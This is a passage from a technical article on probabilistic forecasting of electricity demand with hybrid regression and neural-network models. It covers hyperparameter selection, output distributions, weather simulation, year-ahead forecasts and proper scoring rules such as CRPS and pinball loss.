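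Early stopping limits overfitting in a similar way, by ending training before the weights grow too large. Baviera and Manzoni stop after 50 passes through the data without improvement, or after 500 passes in total. After the grid search, they retrain on the training and validation years together but don't specify which data the stopping rule then uses. Anyone reproducing the model could note the best number of passes in the validation run and use it for the final run.

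These models are small enough to make a thorough search practical. At the speeds Baviera and Manzoni report, trying all 120 combinations would take roughly a day on a laptop. By contrast, *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) reports that one search for a larger price-forecasting network takes weeks on multi-core servers, so it reuses settings that other researchers had found for the German market.

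### Squared error or likelihood as the criterion

Azzone and Baviera train NAX on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) but select its settings by root mean square error. They explain that this measure is standard among power suppliers because it emphasizes periods of high consumption, when electricity often costs more. RNN(p) uses the NLL for both training and selecting settings.

Squared error and likelihood can favour different models. In squared error, an August day with demand of 400 GWh and an error of 24 GWh counts 16 times as much as an April day with demand of 300 GWh and an error of 6 GWh. If the predicted standard deviations are 6% and 2% of demand, both errors are one standard deviation, and each adds 0.5 to the NLL. Selecting on likelihood can therefore favour a model that is more precise in the quiet months, even if it is slightly worse in summer.

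Selecting on squared error has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the spread. Two models with the same means score the same, even if one has intervals half as wide as they should be. This doesn't seem to have harmed NAX in 2012, when its 95% intervals, computed with known weather, contained all but 15 days, but the selection criterion didn't ensure that coverage.

The NLL is also sensitive to rare, large misses. One observation five standard deviations from the mean adds 12.5 to it, as much as 25 days with errors of one standard deviation. The likelihood is the more natural criterion for a planner who will use the whole distribution, provided the planner also checks the root mean square error on peak days.

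### Ten random starts

Baviera and Manzoni averaged each score over ten training runs. For the three-lag New England model, the standard error of 1.0 MWh implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 MWh between single runs, which is more than the average gain from adding the two-hour lag. Anyone comparing two versions of the model on one run each could easily pick the wrong one.

The one-lag London network was even less stable. Its results across runs averaged 36.4 MWh with a standard deviation of about 5 MWh, compared with a standard deviation of 1.2 MWh for the three-lag network.

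Averaging the ten forecasts for each hour lowered the New England pinball loss from 111.6 to 109.0 MWh, the percentage error from 2.08% to 2.02%, and the NLL from 7.39 to 7.36. The improvement in pinball loss is about a third of what the 24-hour lag contributed, and it requires less than two hours of extra computing.

Baviera and Manzoni don't say exactly what they averaged, and the choice affects the spread. Suppose two runs predict means of 0.02 and 0.06, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging the parameters gives a mean of 0.04 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.03. Averaging the densities gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.036, because the difference between the two means adds to the spread. Either way, all ten runs share the same baseline and training years, so the differences between them don't measure error in the trend.

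### Is a Gaussian the right shape?

Baviera and Manzoni used a quantile plot to check whether a normal distribution fit the forecast errors for New England in 2012. They divided each error by its predicted standard deviation and compared the sorted results with the values expected from a standard normal distribution. The points lay close to the diagonal, with small deviations mainly in the tails. They concluded that the normal distribution was appropriate.

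That is reasonable for the middle of the distribution, but the tails matter most to someone planning reserve capacity. A 95% interval can look correct even when the forecast's tails are too thin. If the true errors follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the forecast has the correct standard deviation, the 95% interval contains 94.7% of observations. That difference is too small to notice in one year of data. But errors beyond three standard deviations occur in 1.2% of hours, or about 103 hours a year, instead of the 0.27%, or 24 hours, that a normal distribution predicts.

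The plot also pools all hours, so tails that are too heavy in summer and too light in winter could partly cancel. And it uses known weather, whereas a forecast made with uncertain future temperatures is an average of many normal densities, which generally isn't normal.

### Other output distributions

Electricity prices have far heavier tails than demand, so researchers on prices have tried more alternatives. In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022), Marcjasz and colleagues built a network that outputs either the two parameters of a normal distribution or the four of Johnson's SU distribution. The latter stretches a normal variable through a hyperbolic sine, which gives a simple formula for its percentiles:

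$$q_\tau = \xi + \lambda \sinh\!\left(\frac{z_\tau - \gamma}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the standard normal percentile, $\xi$ sets the location and $\lambda$ the scale. A non-zero $\gamma$ makes the distribution lopsided, and a smaller $\delta$ makes the tails heavier.

There is good evidence that Johnson's SU distribution suits electricity prices. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) cites a 2018 comparison by Gianfreda and Bunn in which it fitted electricity data significantly better than the normal distribution. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) compared it with the normal and the related sinh-arcsinh distribution. Johnson's SU gave the best probabilistic forecasts overall, particularly in both tails, when all four parameters could change with the inputs.

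The same flexibility is harder to justify in a small model. If NAX output and fed back four parameters, it would have 61 weights instead of 47. The harder problem is that three years of data contain only about 11 days in the most extreme 1%, too few to learn how the tails change with the weather. Keeping $\gamma$ and $\delta$ constant would add just two parameters.

A Student-t output needs only one extra parameter and limits the influence of extreme errors. In Seitzer and colleagues' tests, it matched the best likelihood on ten of twelve datasets, while the Gaussian did so on three. Its means were usually less accurate than those from the beta-weighted loss, but they were more accurate on the small yacht dataset.

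A mixture of Gaussians suits a variable with distinct states, such as the power use of a factory that is either running or shut. Brusaferri and colleagues used one for Italian electricity prices and obtained better forecasts than an earlier Bayesian network. But their model was also recurrent, unlike the earlier one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture. A mixture is less useful for the total demand of six states, because individual on-off decisions largely average out.

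Peignon, Rossi and Thomas (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles*, combined two skewed Student-t distributions to forecast simulated series that grow rapidly and then collapse. When the forecast had two peaks, the 95% intervals contained between 84% and 94% of the outcomes. When the forecast had one peak, an ordinary network trained on squared error had a lower point error in all fifteen settings. They didn't test a Gaussian output, and they trained each network on 10,000 observations, so the results provide little evidence about a network trained on three years of daily demand.

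A network can also be trained on the pinball loss to output percentiles directly, which removes the need to choose a distribution. Electricity forecasters often use the same loss to score forecasts. However, the predicted percentiles can cross, so that the 90th comes out above the 95th. With 99 percentiles, NAX's output layer would also grow from 8 weights to 396, and it would be unclear which percentiles to feed back.

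No published test of NAX or RNN(p) uses a different output distribution. The easiest experiment would leave the network as it is and change only the shape of the forecast distribution afterwards. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* does something similar for prices by fitting a Johnson's SU distribution to past forecast errors and adding its percentiles to each new point forecast. For a demand hybrid, the errors should first be divided by their predicted standard deviations so that the forecast keeps its wider spread in summer.

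## Producing forecasts with known and unknown weather

Suppose the baseline for a July day is 350 GWh, and the network predicts a residual with a mean of +0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Log demand is then normal with a mean of log 350 + 0.10 = 5.958, and the exponential of 5.958 gives the median forecast, 386.8 GWh. With 1.96 × 0.03 = 0.0588, the ends of the 95% interval are:

$$350\,e^{0.10-0.0588} = 364.7, \qquad 350\,e^{0.10+0.0588} = 410.2$$

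The interval is therefore about 365 to 410 GWh.

Both NAX and RNN(p) work with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training data, so the network's raw outputs must be converted back to the scale of the residuals before this step. If the training residuals ran from −0.20 to +0.30, a raw mean of 0.60 would become −0.20 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10, and a raw standard deviation of 0.06 would become 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.03. The minimum is added only to the mean. It is easy to add it to the standard deviation by mistake, which here would make the standard deviation negative.

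Taking the exponential of a percentile of log demand gives the same percentile of demand, because the exponential function preserves order. Demand is below 410 GWh exactly when log demand is below log 410, so both have the same probability. The mean doesn't convert this way, because the exponential stretches high values more than low ones. If log demand is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, mean demand is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. In the example this adds only 0.2 GWh. With a standard deviation of 0.13, which is realistic when the weather is unknown, it adds 0.8%, or about 3 GWh a day. The expected total for a year is the sum of the daily means, so adding up the daily medians would underestimate it.

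### Running a whole year without new demand data

To forecast 2012, Azzone and Baviera fitted both parts of NAX to data up to 31 December 2011 and gave the model no demand figures after that date. The regression needs only the calendar, so it produces the baseline for all 365 dates at once. The network then processes the dates in order, using each day's outputs as inputs for the next day. Baviera and Manzoni do the same hour by hour for a full year in a single run.

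Errors in demand can't build up over such a run, because the network never receives them. The predicted spread also doesn't depend on the horizon. A day in December gets as narrow an interval as a day in January with similar weather effects, even though the trend's error has had eleven more months to grow. GPX starts from the last observed demand, and its intervals widen during the first few weeks and then level off.

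Some evidence supports ignoring the horizon after the first week or so. Bashiri Behmiri, Fezzi and Ravazzolo (2023), in *Incorporating air temperature into mid-term electricity load forecasting models*, forecast Italy's daily load at horizons from one day to six months. Even with the true temperatures, the error of their best models nearly doubled over that range. Most of the increase came in the first few days, and a forecast for one month ahead was only slightly more accurate than one for six months ahead.

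The first few days are where a year-long run wastes information. If demand on 31 December was 4% above its forecast, it will probably be high on 1 January too. de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, use a simple correction for this in their forecasts of French demand. For each percentile forecast $\hat q_t$ and each horizon $h$, they fit two numbers, $a_h$ and $b_h$:

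$$\hat q_t^{\,\text{new}} = \hat q_t + a_h\,(y_{t-h}-\hat q_{t-h}) + b_h$$

The first term carries over part of the latest known error and matters most at horizons of a few hours. The constant $b_h$ becomes more important beyond 24 hours, where it widens the forecast. A forecaster could add the same correction to the first week of NAX's output.

### From days to monthly totals

A gas supplier or a power station's fuel buyer may care more about a month's total than about any single day. Suppose demand averages 350 GWh over 30 days, for a total of 10,500 GWh, and each day's forecast has a standard deviation of 2%. The uncertainty of the total depends on how closely the errors on different days move together, which the daily densities don't show. If neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho$ and the correlation fades geometrically, the standard deviation of the average over $n$ days is

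$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)\rho^k}$$

| Correlation between neighbouring days | Standard deviation of the 30-day mean | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% | ±75 GWh |
| 0.5 | 0.62% | ±127 GWh |
| 0.8 | 1.01% | ±208 GWh |
| 1 | 2.00% | ±412 GWh |

The last row shows the interval a planner gets by adding up the lower ends of the 30 daily intervals and, separately, the upper ends. If the true correlation is 0.5, this interval is more than three times as wide as it should be, while the one that assumes independence is about 40% too narrow.

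An error in the trend is worse because all 30 days share it. If the baseline could be off by 1% for the whole month, the standard deviation in the second row rises from 0.62% to 1.18%.

Dependence between forecast errors on different days also affects forecasts of peak demand. Suppose demand has a 5% chance of exceeding capacity on each of ten hot days. The chance of at least one shortfall is about 40% if the errors are independent and 5% if they are identical.

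A planner can use the covariance matrix from GPX, the model of Baviera and Messuti, to draw 30 daily residuals from their joint distribution. The planner then runs them through the regression with its autoregressive term, takes exponentials and adds up the daily values. Repeating this ten thousand times gives the distribution of the monthly total. Simulation is necessary because there is no simple formula for the percentiles of a sum of log-normal variables.

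NAX needs an extra step to produce such paths. One option is to divide each past forecast error by its predicted standard deviation, draw runs of consecutive scaled errors, and multiply them by the standard deviations predicted for the new dates. The errors should come from a year outside the training data, since errors on the training years are likely to be too small. *Density forecasting for long-term peak electricity demand* (Hyndman and Fan, 2008) also resamples residuals, and combines them with simulated temperatures and assumed economic scenarios. The economic scenarios cover a source of error that NAX leaves out because it simply extends its trend.

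A more ambitious approach is to let the model predict the correlations. *Additive Covariance Matrix Models* (Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues, 2022) does this for net demand in the 14 regions of Great Britain's grid. Its model predicts 14 means and 105 numbers that determine the covariance matrix, and each can depend on the season and the weather. The predicted correlation between densely populated areas such as London and the West Midlands was strong on the morning of New Year's Eve 2018, but regional correlations were weak on an August night. The paper models correlations between places rather than days, but it builds the matrix from regressions of each value on the ones before it, so the method suits values in time order even better than regions. The obstacle is the number of values the model must predict, which is 324, including the means, for just the 24 hours of one day.

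### Averaging over possible weather

For an unknown-weather forecast, a planner can simulate many possible years of temperature and run the network through each one. Path $i$ gives its own mean $\mu_t^{(i)}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t^{(i)}$ for day $t$. If all $N$ paths are equally likely, the probability that the residual is below any value $K$ is the average over the paths:

$$P(R_t<K) \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\!\left(\frac{K-\mu_t^{(i)}}{\sigma_t^{(i)}}\right)$$

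where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The variance of this mixture has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_t) = \text{average of } \big(\sigma_t^{(i)}\big)^2 \;+\; \text{variance of } \mu_t^{(i)}$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if the weather were known. The second comes from not knowing the weather.

The made-up three-unit network used earlier to show a seasonal temperature response shows roughly how large they are. Suppose a July day is equally likely to be at its normal temperature, 10°F cooler or 10°F warmer.

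| Temperature | Network mean | Network standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °F below normal | −0.14 | 0.034 |
| Normal | 0.00 | 0.045 |
| 10 °F above normal | +0.15 | 0.056 |

The average predicted variance is 0.0021 and the variance of the three means is 0.0140, so the weather accounts for 87% of the total variance. The combined standard deviation is 0.127. With a baseline of 350 GWh, the 95% interval is 320 to 382 GWh if the day is known to be normal, and 290 to 441 GWh if the temperature is unknown.

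The second interval comes from solving the mixture formula for the values of $K$ with probabilities of 2.5% and 97.5%. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would give 274 to 450 GWh.

The average of the three means is almost zero because the baseline already includes average July weather. When the temperature is unknown, the positive and negative corrections therefore cancel, and the central forecast is close to the baseline. In that case, the network can still improve the spread, but it does little to improve the centre.

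### Simulating a year of temperatures

Azzone and Baviera build their temperature paths from blocks of consecutive days in past years, using a method from Hyndman and Fan. Drawing each day separately could put a day from a heat wave next to a day from a cold spell. Goude, Massart and Poggi address the same problem in random forests for electricity load. Ordinary resampling treats the observations as independent and loses their order, so they also draw blocks of consecutive observations.

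Azzone and Baviera build each simulated year from blocks of random length, from 4 to 10 days. Each block comes from the same time of year in a randomly chosen year between 2007 and 2011, shifted by up to three days. If the first block covers 1 to 7 January, the second might be nine days long and start on 9 January 2009, one day later than its place in the simulated year. They add blocks until 31 December and repeat the process 2,000 times.

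The large number of paths is a little misleading because, with five source years and seven possible shifts, the temperature for any date comes from only about 35 observed days. Simulating more paths reduces the random noise in the calculation but adds no new weather. If a severe heat wave has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, the chance that five source years contain at least one is only 23%.

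Hyndman's code, *temp_bootstrap*, deals with this by shifting all the temperatures in a block by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. If the block's maximum is above 42 degrees (presumably Celsius, since the model is for Australia), the code adds a second random shift, whose standard deviation grows by 0.4 for every degree above 42. A block that peaks at 45 degrees can easily become a degree hotter or cooler. Azzone and Baviera leave out these shifts to stay close to the observed temperatures, so no simulated day is hotter than the hottest day in their five source years.

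Other versions of the method use different settings. *dbl_block_bs*, a resampling function associated with the 2017 forecasting competition, has a default block length of about 14 days and makes 100 simulations. Hyndman and Fan's *simulate_ddemand* uses 1,000 simulated years and shifts of up to five days by default. Longer blocks preserve longer spells of weather but can be combined in fewer ways.

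Block length also affects monthly totals. Each path covers the whole year and captures how weather effects on neighbouring days move together, so summing each path's days within a month gives a distribution for that month's total. But each block comes from an independently chosen year, so a July that is hot throughout requires four or five hot blocks in a row. If warm spells tend to last longer than a week or two, the method will produce too few such Julys, and the interval for the month's total will be too narrow even if the intervals for single days are right.

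More source years would provide more extremes, but older years may not represent the current climate. *Analysis of changes in peak temperature impact on energy demand* (Ekanayake, Boland and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperature extremes in South Australia have increased significantly over recent decades, which raises the demand for cooling. Resampling without adjusting for warming assumes that next summer will resemble a random mixture of past ones.

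### The results for 2012

Azzone and Baviera applied this procedure to New England's 2012 demand. These are the errors of the central forecasts:

| Forecast | Root mean square error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, no weather | 26.69 GWh | 6.00% |
| NAX, simulated weather | 28.99 GWh | 6.01% |
| NAX, known weather | 8.10 GWh | 1.74% |

With simulated weather, NAX's percentage error was almost equal to the regression's, as it should be if the corrections average out to zero. But its root mean square error was 9% higher, so the corrections did not cancel completely, possibly because the simulated weather came from 2007–2011 while the baseline reflected the average weather of 2009–2011. One test year is too little to tell whether the difference would persist.

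The intervals worsened much less. Demand fell outside the 95% interval on 22 days, so coverage was 94.0%. Azzone and Baviera also compared the densities for one day in each season. The January and July densities became much wider when the temperature was unknown, but those for April and October hardly changed. In spring and autumn, temperatures are near the flat bottom of the demand curve, so an error of a few degrees has little effect.

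This seasonal variation in width is the main thing NAX could still offer a planner who has to commit a year ahead, but it is unclear how useful it is. Azzone and Baviera give no pinball loss or likelihood for the simulated-weather forecast, and good coverage alone doesn't prove that a density is better than a simpler one. A natural comparison would be the regression with a separate standard deviation for each month, estimated from its own past residuals. That takes a few minutes to calculate and needs no weather data.

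### Planning a year ahead

Further improvements to the network would barely affect the accuracy of the year-ahead central forecast. If the known-weather error and the weather's contribution are independent, their squares add, and the known-weather error makes up only 8% of the total squared error in 2012. Halving it from 8.10 to 4.05 GWh would lower the overall error from 28.99 to about 28.1 GWh. The 1.74% error therefore greatly understates the error a planner can expect a year ahead, and contracts or reserves based on it would leave far too little margin.

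The known-weather forecast is still useful for conditional questions, such as how much electricity the region would use if next July were ten degrees hotter than normal. For one day in that July, the invented network gives a median of 407 GWh and a 95% interval of 364 to 454 GWh. The regression alone can't be used for this question, because it gives 350 GWh whatever the temperature. The share of simulated paths that contain such a July gives a rough probability for the scenario.

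Scenarios also make the forecast easier to check. If July turns out ten degrees above normal, the planner can compare demand with the forecast for that weather and see whether the error came from the model or the temperature. The same method works for past years. After a mild winter, running the network with normal temperatures gives an estimate of what demand would have been in an average winter, which helps to show whether a fall in demand was due to the weather.

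These uses depend on weather that resembles the training data, because NAX's response levels off in extreme heat.

### How the cost of unknown weather grows with the horizon

Weather forecasts greatly reduce the problem a day or two ahead. In the Italian study, Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues measured how far ahead that help lasts. They trained regressions and small feedforward networks on one year of data at a time and tested them on 2018 and 2019. They gave the models either no temperature, the true temperature or a simple prediction of it. The prediction was either the temperature on the day the forecast was issued or the average for the same date in the previous five years. The issue-day temperature had an error of 2.5 °F one day ahead and 5.1 °F a week ahead. The five-year average had an error of 4.3 °F at every horizon and was more accurate from the fourth day on.

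The table gives the root mean square error in GWh of the best model of each type. Average load was 33.25 GWh.

| Horizon | Regression: none | Regression: predicted | Regression: true | Network: none | Network: predicted | Network: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 7 days | 2.31 | 2.26 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| 1 month | 2.42 | 2.37 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
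| 6 months | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

Forecasts made one day ahead were nearly as accurate with predicted temperatures as with true ones. At horizons of a month or more, the neural networks did better without temperature than with predicted temperatures. The regressions still improved slightly with predicted temperatures, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues nevertheless recommend including predicted temperatures at every horizon, especially in regressions. Their results clearly support this for the first few days, but only weakly after that.

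Part of the networks' loss may come from using one average temperature instead of many simulated ones. In the study's regression with temperature and month effects, load falls by 0.15 GWh per degree below 60 °F and rises by 0.41 GWh per degree above it. If a spring day is equally likely to be 56 °F or 64 °F, average load is 1.12 GWh higher than at 60 °F, about 3% of mean load, but a model given only the average temperature forecasts the load at 60 °F. Running each temperature through the model separately, as Azzone and Baviera do, avoids this bias.

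Knowing the true temperature improved the six-month network forecast for Italy by only 2%, whereas in New England it cut NAX's error by more than two-thirds. Much of Italy's heating uses gas, and the study represented the whole country by the average of Rome and Milan. The accuracy lost by not knowing the weather therefore differs greatly between regions, so a planner should measure it on local data.

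For Italian household gas demand, Fabbiani, Marziali and De Nicolao (2020), in *Forecasting residential gas demand*, derived a formula for the penalty. Demand rises in a roughly straight line as the temperature falls below 18 °C and hardly responds above it. If temperature forecasts have an error variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the demand forecast is

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma_0^2 + P(T<18)\,\alpha^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

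where $\sigma_0^2$ is the error with known temperature and $\alpha$ is the change in demand per degree. This is the same split as in the mixture, with a straight line in place of the network. For 2015–2017, days below 18 °C made up 63% of the total and $\alpha$ was 10.56 million cubic metres per degree.

The forecasts were for one day ahead, with a temperature error of only about 0.25 °C. Replacing true temperatures with forecasts raised the neural network's mean squared error from 13.32 to 16.32, so temperature errors accounted for 18% of the higher figure. The formula had predicted a slightly larger increase.

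The same formula squares the temperature error, so its share of the total squared error grows quickly. That share would reach half at a temperature error of 0.44 °C. At 2.4 °C, about the error of the five-year average in the electricity study, the root mean square error would be more than five times its known-weather value. This is a rough extrapolation, but it is of the same order as NAX's increase from 8.10 to 28.99 GWh.

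### Using several weather forecasts

At short horizons, disagreement between weather forecasts can help set the width of a demand forecast. De Vilmarest and colleagues tested this on French national demand 24 hours ahead, using one weather forecast from Météo-France and two from the European weather centre ECMWF. One of the ECMWF forecasts came from its ensemble system, which runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The temperatures in any two of the three forecasts typically differed by 0.6 to 0.7 °C.

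They first made a separate demand forecast from each source and averaged the three. In 2024 the forecast from the best single source had a root mean square error of 1,000 MW, compared with 957 MW for the plain average. More elaborate weights did no better that year. They then modelled the spread of the remaining errors, using the standard deviation of the three demand forecasts as one input.

The full method reduced the pinball loss by 21% at the 1st percentile and 17% at the 99th, compared with a simpler model that used only Météo-France's forecast. Most of this gain came from averaging the sources and letting the spread vary with weather and season, which alone reduced the loss by 18% and 11%. The disagreement between sources added the rest, and it helped more at the 99th percentile, where the concern is a shortage of power.

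A hybrid could use the same information by adding the disagreement to the network's inputs, or by running the network on each member of an ensemble and applying the mixture formula. For a longer forecast, each path could follow an ensemble member until the weather forecast ends, then continue with resampled blocks. Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, plans to use ensemble forecasts and to include margins for weather uncertainty when it calculates reserves (*Temperature Forecast Analysis for Winter 2023*, 2024). No published study tests NAX or RNN(p) with ensemble forecasts.

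## Scoring the forecasts and checking their intervals

Suppose demand on the example July day turns out to be 400 GWh. The forecast median was 386.8 GWh, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in logs, so the outcome is $\log(400/386.8)/0.03 = 1.12$ standard deviations above the median. This one outcome can't show whether the density was right, because even with a perfect density, demand would be at least that far from the median on about a quarter of days. A forecaster has to judge many densities together, with only one observation for each.

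### Calibration and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes two qualities of a probabilistic forecast. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. For example, demand should exceed the forecast 90th percentile on about 10% of days. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast densities are, and it depends only on the forecasts. The aim is to make the densities as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

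A simulation shows why calibration isn't enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues that density. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster mixes the right density with a copy shifted up or down by one unit. The Hamill forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random from three densities, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

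| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals and the best value on both scores in the last two columns. The climatological forecaster roughly resembles a calendar regression with a fixed spread. Its intervals cover outcomes at close to the stated rate, but they are 41% wider than those of a forecaster who knows the day's conditions.

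### What makes a score proper

A score gives each pair of forecast and outcome a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the density $G$ can't expect a lower penalty by reporting some other density $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,[S(G,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,[S(F,y)]$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every density other than the true one has a higher expected penalty. The gap between actual and stated coverage is not strictly proper. A forecaster could reach 95% coverage without knowing anything about demand by issuing infinitely wide intervals on 95% of days and very narrow ones on the rest. Average width is not strictly proper either, because a forecaster can minimize it by always reporting a width of zero.

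Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe how the average of any proper score splits into three parts: the uncertainty of the outcome, minus a reward for telling different days apart, plus a penalty for miscalibration. A lower score can therefore come from better information, better calibration or both.

**Pinball loss** scores a single percentile. If $\hat y_q$ is the forecast for percentile level $q$ and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is

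$$P_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y_q) & \text{if } y\ge \hat y_q\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y_q-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y_q\end{cases}$$

Raising $\hat y_q$ slightly lowers the loss by $q$ per unit when demand is above it and raises the loss by $1-q$ per unit when demand is below it. These effects balance on average when demand falls below $\hat y_q$ with probability $q$, as the definition of a percentile requires. The example forecast has a 90th percentile of 402.0 GWh, so an outcome of 400 GWh gives a loss of $0.1\times 2.0 = 0.2$ GWh. Averaging this loss over percentiles 1 to 99 gives the average pinball loss (APL) used earlier.

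**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** compares the whole cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(u)-\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}\big)^2\,du = \mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form makes the score easy to calculate from simulated demand, as in an unknown-weather forecast. For a normal density, with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, the first expectation is $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)]$ and the second is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so

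$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\Big[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With $\sigma=0.03$ and $z=1.12$, this gives 0.0206 in logs, or about 2% of demand. The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels, so the APL is very nearly half of it.

**The log score** is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from training, computed on new data. Its value depends on the units of the outcome, because converting a density for log demand into one for demand adds $\log y$ to the score. The example's score is −1.96 for log demand and 4.03 for demand in GWh. Baviera and Manzoni report an NLL of 7.39 for their best New England model, which makes sense only if demand is in megawatt-hours. The difference between two models' scores on the same data doesn't depend on the units.

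**The Winkler score** applies to an interval with limits $L$ and $U$ and a stated miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05:

$$W = (U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0)$$

The Winkler score for each day is the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the observation falls outside it. For a 95% interval, each GWh outside adds 40 GWh to the score. The Winkler score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two limits, so it is also proper.

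Here are the scores of the example forecast for the actual outcome and for a much more extreme one. All are in GWh except the log score.

| Score | Demand of 400 GWh | Demand of 430 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, 10th percentile | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Pinball loss, median | 6.6 | 21.6 |
| Pinball loss, 90th percentile | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| CRPS | 8.1 | 36.5 |
| Winkler score, 95% interval | 45.5 | 836 |
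| Log score | 4.03 | 9.70 |

### Pinball loss is not a measure of sharpness

Azzone and Baviera present pinball loss as their measure of sharpness, and Baviera and Messuti do the same for GPX. This is a slip, because the loss depends on the outcomes and penalizes poor calibration. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a forecaster states 0.015, the densities are twice as sharp, but the expected CRPS is 8% higher than if the forecaster had stated 0.03. Stating 0.06 raises it by 16%.

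The slip matters for interpreting the results. NAX's low pinball loss shows that its densities are better overall, but not how much of the gain comes from narrower intervals. Neither paper reports the average interval widths, which would show this.

A symmetric plot of pinball loss against percentile is evidence against a bias or a lopsided error, but it is little evidence that the tails have the right width, because a forecast with half the correct spread would also produce a symmetric plot. Both papers also take this symmetry as a sign that the forecast describes the two tails equally well.

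The tails also have little influence on the average. For a calibrated normal forecast, the expected loss at percentile level $q$ is $\sigma\varphi(z_q)$, where $z_q$ is the standard normal percentile. This loss is 15 times larger at the median than at the 99th percentile. The ten outermost percentiles, 1 to 5 and 95 to 99, contribute only about 2% of the APL. A planner buying reserve capacity should look at the loss for the 95th or 99th percentile separately.

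### When the scores disagree

Any two proper scores rank the true density best on average, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose forecaster A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.033, and A states it correctly. Forecaster B is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.030, but states it as 0.015. B's CRPS is about 2% better, but A's log score is better by 0.71, which is a large difference. B's nominal 95% intervals contain only 67% of outcomes, so a planner who uses intervals should prefer A.

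The disagreement arises because the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the size of a large miss, while the Gaussian log score grows with its square. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the CRPS as the more robust of the two. This robustness is useful if the extreme values are meter faults, but less useful if they are heat waves. Tyralis and Papacharalampous explain that the log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the observed value. The CRPS also gives some credit for probability placed near that value.

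Like squared error, the APL gives more weight to periods of high and volatile demand than the log score does.

In Baviera and Manzoni's tables, APL and NLL sometimes rank two models differently. In New England in 2012, a Transformer (a larger type of neural network) had a better APL than the one-lag RNN(p), 119.1 against 122.1 MWh, but a worse NLL, 7.50 against 7.47. The same happened in London, by smaller margins. All these gaps are close to the variation between training runs, and the Transformer did better on both scores in the other two New England test years.

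### Coverage plots and histograms

A coverage plot shows the stated level of each interval on one axis and the share of outcomes inside it on the other. Intervals are too narrow where the points fall below the diagonal and too wide where they fall above it. In Azzone and Baviera's plot for 2012, NAX is close to the diagonal at high levels and closer than GPX. They note that the plain regression and ARX look better still, and attribute this to much wider intervals. But width alone doesn't produce good calibration. These models have larger errors, so their intervals have to be wider to be calibrated.

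The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the full density. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the outcome:

$$p_t = F_t(y_t)$$

The probability integral transform (PIT) value for the example day is $\Phi(1.12)=0.87$. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape usually means that the densities are too narrow, since too many outcomes fall in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

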